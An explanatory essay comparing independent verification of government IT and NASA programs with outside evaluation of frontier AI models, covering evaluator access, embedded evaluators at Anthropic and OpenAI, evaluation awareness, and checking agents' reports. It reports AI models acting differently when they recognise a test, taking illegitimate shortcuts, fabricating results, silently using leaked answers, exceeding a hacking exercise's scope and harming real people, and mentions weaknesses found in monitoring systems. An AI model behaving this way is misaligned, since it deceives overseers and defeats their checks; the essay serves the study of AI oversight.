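GAO's *Information Technology* (2011) examined how the Department of Homeland Security used independent checks on its largest IT programs. Of the 41 programs that answered GAO's questions, 35 had planned, started or completed such checks. GAO studied eight programs in detail, whose checks cost about $91 million in total.

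None of the eight programs ensured that its checkers were fully independent technically, managerially and financially. One program, which was replacing an investigations system for immigration and customs officers, required its checker to certify in writing that it had all three kinds of independence, but the program's own manager supervised the checker. GAO also rated each program on five elements of good practice, including how it chose what to check and how it oversaw the work, and found an element fully met in only two of the 40 ratings.

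The department did not require programs to have a process for responding to findings. For example, the checker for a new cargo-processing system reported to the program, but the plan did not explain what the program would do with the reports. Congress had required the department to certify that this system and two others had a checker under contract before it could spend certain funds in 2007, but this condition did not ensure that anyone would act on the checkers' reports.

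Department officials did not know how many programs used independent checks, what the checks cost or whether they worked. GAO also did not measure how many findings the programs had fixed, so its review shows that the arrangements were weak but not how much harm they did. The department agreed to write a stronger policy, set up a team to oversee the checks and collect data on their results.

A more encouraging 2025 GAO audit found that a program to replace the Department of Veterans Affairs' financial systems had adopted nine of ten recommended practices for independent checks and part of the tenth. One program in a different department can't show that checks have improved across the government. The practices also concern how an agency sets up a check, and a well-designed check can still produce findings that nobody acts on.

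### Where a finding can be lost

A project's staff can press for milder wording when they see a draft report, and some members of NASA's review boards had felt such pressure. In Oregon, First Data found no sign that Maximus had softened its reports, but the project later softened the findings in its own summaries. One safeguard is to publish the comments on the draft. Accuity, which checked the replacement of Hawaii's child support system, attached a log of these comments to a 2025 report. Readers had good reason to want to see them, because the department that owned the project had hired Accuity.

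A finding can also reach only the people it criticises. Hawaii now requires its chief information officer to send IV&V reports to the legislature within ten days of receiving them. The Hawai‘i Office of Enterprise Technology Services (2026) sent one on the state's new unemployment insurance system. Nevada posted Plante Moran's *Final Monthly IV&V Report* (2025), which reviewed a state computer project, on the project's public website. Under either arrangement, Oregon's legislators could have read Maximus's ratings without relying on King, though someone would still have had to read them and ask questions.

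Publishing a reviewer's findings doesn't set a deadline for fixing them. A 2014 Oregon bill proposed outside checks for all state computer projects costing more than $5 million. The reports would go to senior state officials, who would have to act on any problems. Accuity's report in Hawaii includes a log of earlier findings, which makes it easier to notice when a project has left a problem unsolved for months.

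A project can launch on schedule despite an urgent finding if nobody is willing to delay it. California's Department of Technology oversees other agencies' computer projects, but the state auditor found that it repeatedly did too little when those projects struggled, GovTech reported. The auditor doubted that the department could make hard decisions such as suspending a risky project, partly because it answers to the same governor as those agencies.

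Managers can more easily decide to change a plan if they agree in advance which results would trigger the change. Cover Oregon did this for its site's connection to Medicaid and eventually arranged to enrol people manually, but it set no such triggers for the site as a whole.

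## What outside evaluators of AI models are allowed to see

Under the federal rule on state benefit systems, a checker must send its results to the federal government and the state at the same time. Outside evaluators of AI models have rarely had a right like this. The company that builds a model usually decides who may test it, what they may examine and how much they may publish. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, began admitting embedded evaluators, who work inside the company and can see material that outsiders had seldom seen.

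### What there is to examine

A developer first trains a language model on a huge collection of text. This sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Further training teaches the model to be useful and to refuse dangerous requests. The developer saves versions, called checkpoints, along the way and usually adds filters that block some questions and answers. When a user types a question, the model turns it into a series of intermediate values, called activations. Many models also write out rough working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer.

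An evaluator may see only the final answers or some of the material behind them. Each kind of material is needed for a different sort of claim:

| Material | A claim that evaluators can't check without it |
|---|---|
| Outputs | The model refuses to help with a cyberattack |
| Reasoning traces | The model failed a test because it lacked the ability, and was not underperforming on purpose |
| Versions without safety training | The model lacks dangerous knowledge, and does not merely refuse to share it |
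| Weights and activations | Retraining the model on a few examples would not bring back a dangerous ability |
| Training data | The developer removed instructions for making weapons before training |
| Internal documents | The developer's published test results match its private ones |
| Logs | No model has tried to evade monitoring while the company's own staff were using it |
| Staff | Managers follow the written safety procedures even when a launch is late |

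Having the material doesn't settle the claim. A reasoning trace, for example, may not show how the model really reached its answer.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access into four types, partly using terms from software testing. Evaluators with black-box access can only send the model questions and study its answers. Those with grey-box access also see some of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Those with white-box access can examine the weights and activations and retrain the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers everything around the model, including code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results. An evaluator can have a lot of one type and none of another, as NASA did when it had Starliner's hazard reports but had never analysed the simulator data.

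### Why good answers are weak evidence of safety

Thousands of harmless outputs can't prove that a model is safe, because the one output that would prove it dangerous may be too rare to have appeared. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in every 100,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks the question 10,000 times has only about a 9.5 percent chance of seeing that answer (1 − 0.99999^10,000). To have a 95 percent chance, the evaluator would need to ask about 300,000 times. If users ask the question 10 million times, they will get the dangerous answer about 100 times.

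Grey-box access can make this search much shorter. A model writes its answer in small pieces of text, or tokens, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

If a dangerous answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01, its probability is 0.00001, or one in 100,000. An evaluator who can read these probabilities can calculate this without asking the question 300,000 times. But the calculation covers only one exact wording, and the model might express the same idea in many others. The evaluator also has to think of the right question.

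White-box access helps evaluators search for inputs that make a model fail, because they can calculate how small changes to an input would affect its answer. Casper and colleagues noted that researchers had developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models of the time, using full access to a different, openly available model. This shows that white-box methods are useful, but also that evaluators can get some of the benefit without seeing inside the model they are testing.

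Retraining a model can uncover abilities that its refusals hide. In several experiments that Casper and colleagues cite, retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An evaluator who can retrain a model this way learns what someone who stole its weights could get from them.

Activations can provide evidence that a problem is absent, which outputs seldom can. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users by adapting its answers to their politics. A black-box evaluator can only collect conversations and look for flattery, but a white-box evaluator can train a simple program to guess from the model's activations whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the program does no better than chance, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to that difference, although a better program might still succeed.

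When Casper and colleagues published their argument in January 2024, outside tests of the leading private models had been mostly black-box, as far as the public knew. Three of the co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models and would benefit from deeper access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued more cautiously that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. Black-box tests show how a system behaves, work on any kind of model and carry less risk of a leak. The two positions are compatible, since auditors can be given more than the minimum, but those who get only black-box access should make more modest claims.

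### Testing before the final version

More recent arguments for access concern timing and company procedures as much as the model's internals. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders until recently often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. By then the company's staff may have been using the model for months, and it could already have done harm inside the company, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also notes that some models can detect that they are probably being tested.

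*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors examine the whole company. A developer has many models at once, so an evaluator who tests the best-behaved one may miss a riskier version that only employees use. The developer may also change a filter or give the model a new tool after the test. Lockheed and Analex had a similar problem before the Milstar launch, when their simulations used different constants from the rocket's.

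The same proposal sets out four levels of audit and, for each, what the auditors could still miss:

| Level | Main access | What could still escape | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Black-box tests, reasoning traces and a few documents, usually for some weeks | Any deliberate concealment, and systems the company did not disclose | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| Moderate | Some internals, many internal documents and staff interviews, over months | Problems in areas nobody sampled, and hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
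| High | Full internals, detailed logs and all relevant staff, over several years | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

These costs are rough estimates, and the top two levels may not be practical yet. Even a fairly deep audit, at the table's moderate level, assumes the company is not trying to deceive its auditors.

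### Security, trade secrets, cost and immature tools

Each of the companies' objections to deeper access has some merit. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, and every additional person with access is another possible source of a leak. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents, disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. In the May incident, they tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake, but failed. The stolen key only gave access to public models, and METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

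Evaluators can reduce the risk by restricting who sees confidential information. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its researchers discuss unreleased models only by code name (METR, 2026). Companies can also keep the weights on their own servers and let evaluators run white-box tests through a controlled connection, or bring the evaluators on site. Casper and colleagues compare on-site access to the International Atomic Energy Agency's in-person inspections of nuclear facilities.

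Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an evaluator has to learn some of them to do the job. Even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add that people who evaluate several companies might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. But Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be the bigger risk, since AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers.

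Deeper access also takes the developer's time. Its engineers have to set up secure systems, answer questions and supervise visitors, and a longer evaluation may delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model during the evaluation, so the evaluators end up testing an outdated version. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and a single contact person. They don't provide measurements of what this would cost an AI company.

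The case for white-box access is weakest on the tools for analysing models. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that methods for interpreting a model's activations were imperfect, and that nobody knew how to analyse a large model thoroughly. The weights are of little use to an evaluator who has no reliable way to interpret them. For now, internal documents, logs and conversations with staff may be more useful, because people already know how to interpret them.

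### METR inside Anthropic

METR had access to some internal models before it embedded evaluators. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning traces for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks.

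In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving internal access to six staff from METR, an outside evaluator. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), they can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company supplies them with computers and desks. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help criminals. The evaluators are supposed to see that material and tell the public what they conclude from it.

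METR publishes its own risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrow redactions. The company also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

The publication terms had been in dispute. Two days before the announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they worried about trade secrets.

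### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised access at the level of an employee. In November the company announced its first four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scope of their work:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It can choose its own priorities within that run.
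- Apollo Research will investigate whether models work against their developers' intentions in secret, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

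Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry, thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. A company that OpenAI might buy is in an awkward position to criticise OpenAI, although Goodfire's help may still make the models safer.

Transluce published its conditions in unusual detail, which makes it possible to compare them with METR's at Anthropic:

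| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, with raw reasoning traces, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Length | Continuing | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Payment | None, but free use of Anthropic's models | None, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
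| Publication | METR publishes its own assessments | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove confidential details, and METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information, and Transluce can disclose whether this affected its conclusions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the pilot does not give Transluce access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant each request for more access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027.

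The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because the risks of those models are a main reason for embedding evaluators. Transluce can include these results in the unredacted report it gives to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, but the public will learn only about models that OpenAI has already released.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence but can't object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what an employee tells the team only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it another way. Conversations with staff are therefore more useful as leads than as evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo Research may report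 the refusal but not the statement. Thomas Young's NASA board on the Webb telescope could use its interviews more freely, since it only had to leave out the names.

Anthropic and OpenAI each decide for themselves whether to release a model. Transluce can take disagreements about its access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the company's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI said in 2024 could delay a release. Like most of the checkers that governments hire, Transluce can only try to persuade the people with that power.

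### Government institutes and the law

Government institutes have also tested models before release, mostly by agreement with the companies. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that the American and British institutes had helped test its o3 model. The outside assessors of o3 received early checkpoints and the final release candidates. By December 2025, a few projects with government institutes had also tried deeper access to material such as reasoning traces and internal documents, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

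Government evaluators did not always get enough time. Charnock and colleagues report that the British government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests, but they can seldom design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

The European Union comes closest to legally requiring companies to admit evaluators. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, which it does not define precisely, and treats 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, from black-box tests with minimal information to white-box tests with comprehensive information, and suggest using the white-box level when a release depends on the result.

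The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code. An evaluator whom a company has turned away can't use this right without the Commission's support.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the main state laws on advanced AI, rely mostly on companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. As passed in 2025, neither law gives outside evaluators a right to enter a company or examine its models, so they still need the company's permission. California's law does require large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, which may embarrass a company that used none.

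### What evaluators found, and what they could not verify

Access to internal material has already changed some conclusions. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report which argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR also used non-public evidence from its earlier review of a separate Anthropic report on sabotage risk, including five passages missing from that report's public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) found that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the overall risk, and that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of its own tests and other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

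The next report showed why an evaluator needs to see the private version. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two considered plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

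Evaluators can also find problems in short visits. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. That October, METR reported similar results at OpenAI, where a METR employee had worked with someone from Redwood Research, another safety group.

Evaluators still have to take some things on trust. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it gave the company an "assurance checklist" of questions. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. If a company answered such questions wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, an evaluator without the underlying records might not find out. The Phase One Engineering Team had the same difficulty in the 1990s, when it judged TRW's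 missile defense software from data that TRW had helped to process.

Readers of the evaluators' reports must in turn trust the evaluators. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. But much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and outsiders can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

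Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is a poor time to rely on private judgments. Financial auditors can compare a company's accounts with established standards, but AI companies seldom make precise claims about safety, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether a model might escape human control. In verification and validation terms, evaluators often have no specification to verify against. They have to decide both what "safe enough" means and whether a model meets that standard, and other experts can't correct their reasoning without seeing the evidence.

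### How independent is METR at Anthropic?

METR's October assessment can be judged by the three kinds of independence that IEEE defines. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, so most of the work came before Anthropic announced its new arrangement. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

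METR is in a stronger financial position than most of the checkers NASA has used. According to its website, it is funded mainly by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it does use large amounts of free computing from the companies it evaluates. Anthropic could stop supplying this, which would make METR's work more expensive but probably would not end it.

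METR's technical independence was only partial. It did not help build the models and did its own analysis, but its main measurement relied on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. On this measure, Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. IEEE expects a checker who shares a developer's tool to test it for faults. METR did something similar by repeating the calculation in other reasonable ways, and got results from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR could not tell whether Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or its models were less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

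Managerial independence was the weakest of the three. METR could state its main conclusions, but Anthropic decided which non-public evidence it could publish. Anthropic also controls METR's access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the comparison with bank supervisors fails because METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors after a critical report. Anthropic would lose public trust if it expelled METR, especially after promising continuing access, but no published rule prevents it from doing so.

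Gyges also raises the problem of social ties, which IEEE's definitions don't cover. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. A law that guaranteed access would protect METR from being expelled, but it would not stop its staff from being lenient toward their friends. Few people understand these models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those people know one another, so a strict rule against social ties might exclude some of the best evaluators. METR could instead keep people with close ties to Anthropic off the team that assesses it.

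## Checking AI agents that may recognise a test or outmatch the checker

An evaluator with full access and no ties to the company can still misjudge an AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. The agent may behave differently when its situation looks like a test. It may report work it never did, and its answers may be too hard for the evaluator to judge. Evaluators can use other AI models to help, but those models tend to make the same mistakes as one another.

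### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that its situation is probably a test. In some models this recognition appears in answers or reasoning traces, and sometimes it appears only in activations. Evaluators run tests to predict how a model will act in ordinary use, so a good result is weaker evidence if the model acts differently when it recognises a test.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six openly available models from four families and found that all six distinguish internally between evaluation and ordinary use. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than the company's earlier models did. That month, Anthropic described the rates of evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model as significant and "not always verbalized".

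*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic's researchers built to look for unspoken awareness of a test by turning a model's activations into text. One model writes a description of an activation, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding it accurately, so the description has to contain information about the activation. But the training does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the researchers compared the results with those of other methods. In Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed awareness of a test that the model's text never mentioned.

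Anthropic now publishes a related measurement in its system cards, the reports that describe a model's tests. An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each test transcript, and an AI judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internals connect awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. The shares below come from cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong:

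| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

A web summary called *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in about 29 percent of transcripts from the older Claude Mythos Preview, the internals suggested the model was considering that it might be in a test. The figure counts these transcripts whether or not this affected a choice, so it doesn't belong in the same table.

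These rates weaken the evidence from a clean result. When a model never misbehaves in n scenarios, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.3 percent for 1,000 scenarios. But if awareness of a test shaped the model's choices in 430 of those scenarios, only the other 570 are good evidence about real use, and the limit rises to 3/570, or about 0.5 percent. An evaluator who sees only the outputs can't tell which scenarios to exclude.

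Even the remaining 570 may not be a fair sample. In Mythos Preview, clear verbal signs of awareness appeared mainly in the most extreme scenarios and in those that hinted at a test. Excluding these scenarios would remove many of the situations the evaluator most wanted to study. The tools can also miss cases of awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

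A better approach is to measure how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Researchers with access to the model's internals can suppress the signals associated with a test and run the scenario again. If the behaviour stays the same, the clean result is more credible. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, by Yalvaçer, reports that Anthropic studied this in Mythos Preview. In Sonnet 5, the company found only modest effects on behaviour. But cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little or no estimate of the effect's size, or even its direction.

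Evaluators can run a cruder version of this experiment without access to the model's internals. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task that offered a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2, the version of Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs. When the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice called it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, an obvious test could show Fable 5.2 taking such shortcuts at about a fifth of its usual rate.

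AI agents don't always behave better when they suspect a test. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* contrasts two findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that reasoning about a possible test reduced a model's covert misconduct. In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini behaved less ethically when it treated an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a contest.

A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. In a hacking exercise run by the British government's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute then repeated the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned,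 without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Columbia's engineers also had a plausible reason to discount the Crater model's warning. Good behaviour deserves more caution until someone has measured how much it depends on the model recognising a test.

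Engineers who test a valve don't have this problem, because watching a valve doesn't change how often it sticks. Site inspections are a closer comparison, because staff can prepare for them. Oak Ridge's staff knew the Tiger Team was coming and calibrated their instruments in time, but the instruments were still calibrated after the inspectors left. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may show no such lasting improvement.

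Evaluators of AI agents can borrow two practices from rocketry. They can make tests as much like real use as possible, the lesson Leveson drew from Ariane 5 and the Milstar launch, and they can compare their predictions with records of actual use, as the Aerospace Corporation does with flight data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs the company monitored while its own staff used the model. A test with a few hundred scenarios would probably miss something that rare.

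### The agent's report as evidence

An agent usually writes a summary when it finishes a long task, and a busy evaluator may read little else. If the summary overstates the results, an evaluator without the measurements will think the work is better than it is.

Some false reports are hard to notice because the rest of the account is plausible. When peralice tested Fable 5.2, the grading program correctly marked some solutions as cheating, although they looked honest and the grader at first seemed to be at fault. The model's explanations gave slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solutions did.

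The Mythos 5.1 system card describes a more blatant case, in which an early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and produced two strategies. It reported that one "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no way to run code in that session. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had invented the result rather than simply made a mistake, but a log showing that no program had run would have been enough to reject the claim.

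Correct work can also mislead. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 coding tasks with the solution left somewhere in the files, and the model used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1 percent of the time. The sample was small, and some other Claude models did worse. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised a web-search test and obtained the test's answers. Its answers were correct but did not show that it could find information on the web.

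Government checkers learned to ask for raw data, and evaluators of agents should do the same. The scientists who reviewed TRW's missile defense software had only data the contractors had processed, and the inspector on the Webb telescope accepted a technician's word about the wiring. For agents, the raw data are the code, the files and an automatic record of every command. The record is useful only if it is created by the computer running the agent rather than by the agent itself.

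Evaluators can also repeat the work, which is much easier with software than with a rocket. Suppose an agent reports 200 results, of which ten are false. An evaluator who repeats 20 of them, chosen at random, has about a 66 percent chance of finding at least one false result. With 50, the chance rises to about 95 percent. A single false result would justify checking the rest, though repeating a long series of experiments could be expensive.

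Interviews are less useful for checking agents. Thomas Young's board learned why mistakes had happened at Northrop by talking to staff in confidence. An agent will also explain itself if asked, but its explanation is one more output to check. Young's board wanted people to take responsibility for what they signed. An agent has no job or reputation to lose if its report is false, so the company that built it or the person who used it has to take that responsibility.

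Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. This improvement is welcome, but evaluators may be tempted to stop checking because of it, as the Titan program office was tempted by a good record to stop monitoring the Centaur's software.

Repeating an experiment verifies the numbers, but someone still has to judge whether the research was worth doing. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The newsletter argues that tests limited to easily verified tasks reveal little about how well agents do this kind of work.

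### When the checker is wrong

Judging an agent's work is harder when the agent knows more than the person marking it. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. The researchers had the agents calculate numbers that would be hard to guess, then compared them with the specialists' answers. They did this to avoid relying on an AI judge, which might misread an equation written in unfamiliar notation.

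OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. The researchers had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the specialists corrected these, Astra's answers to those problems all proved right. An automated analysis also found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, so the researchers accepted the agents' different choices.

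This becomes common as agents improve. Suppose the answer key is wrong on six problems in 100, and a weak agent gets those six right but 30 others wrong. It disagrees with the key 36 times, and only one disagreement in six comes from an error in the key. A strong agent that gets the same six right and only two others wrong disagrees eight times, and six of those disagreements come from errors in the key. Most of the checker's findings are then false alarms, which makes the two real errors easy to dismiss.

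Rechecking only the disagreements misses any mistake that a specialist and an agent both make, because their answers match. This could have happened here, because some specialists used AI tools to solve their own problems. The researchers mention this use of AI as a possible source of leaked answers, but it also makes the answer key less independent of the agents. They could reduce the risk by having a different specialist rework a random sample of the matching answers without AI.

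The Fairmont facility's extra review of serious findings would help with false alarms, as would the tiger teams' practice of letting a program correct factual errors before the final report. In both cases, the evaluator leaves a disagreement open until someone has worked out who is right.

NASA's procedure for settling disputes is harder to copy, because it depends on someone higher up understanding both arguments. The physicists could recognise their own errors once they knew where to look, which is often easier than avoiding them. If agents produce work that no specialist can follow, nobody higher up will be able to settle a dispute about it.

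A weaker checker can still be useful. The Shuttle's small team of outside checkers found dangerous errors at the interface between IBM's and Rockwell's software. Evaluators don't need to be better physicists than an agent to notice that it used the wrong starting data. Chandra and colleagues found mistakes in other models' work that an expert would consider obvious, such as using formulas for five dimensions in a four-dimensional problem.

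These problems also had definite answers, so the disputes could be settled. An evaluator judging whether an agent's plan for running a power station is safe has no such answer to check against.

### Second opinions from other models

Since people can't read everything agents produce, evaluators often use other models to judge it. Agreement among several models is strong evidence only if they don't share the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the errors of ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means two judges always err together. They concluded that the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

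A standard formula gives the same answer. If every pair among n judges has a correlation of r, together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, this is 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. Adding more judges soon stops helping:

| AI judges | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 3.5 |
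| 100 | 4.6 |

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five.

Suppose an evaluator adds a second judge, and each judge is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1 percent of cases. With a correlation of 0.21, this rises to 0.1² + 0.21 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 2.9 percent, so the second judge repeats 29 percent of the first one's errors instead of 10 percent. The second judge is still worth having because it catches the other 71 percent, but the evaluator should be less confident when the two agree than if their errors were independent.

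Shared errors can also change which system appears to be better. In up to 28 percent of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, one system looked significantly better only when the analysis ignored the correlation.

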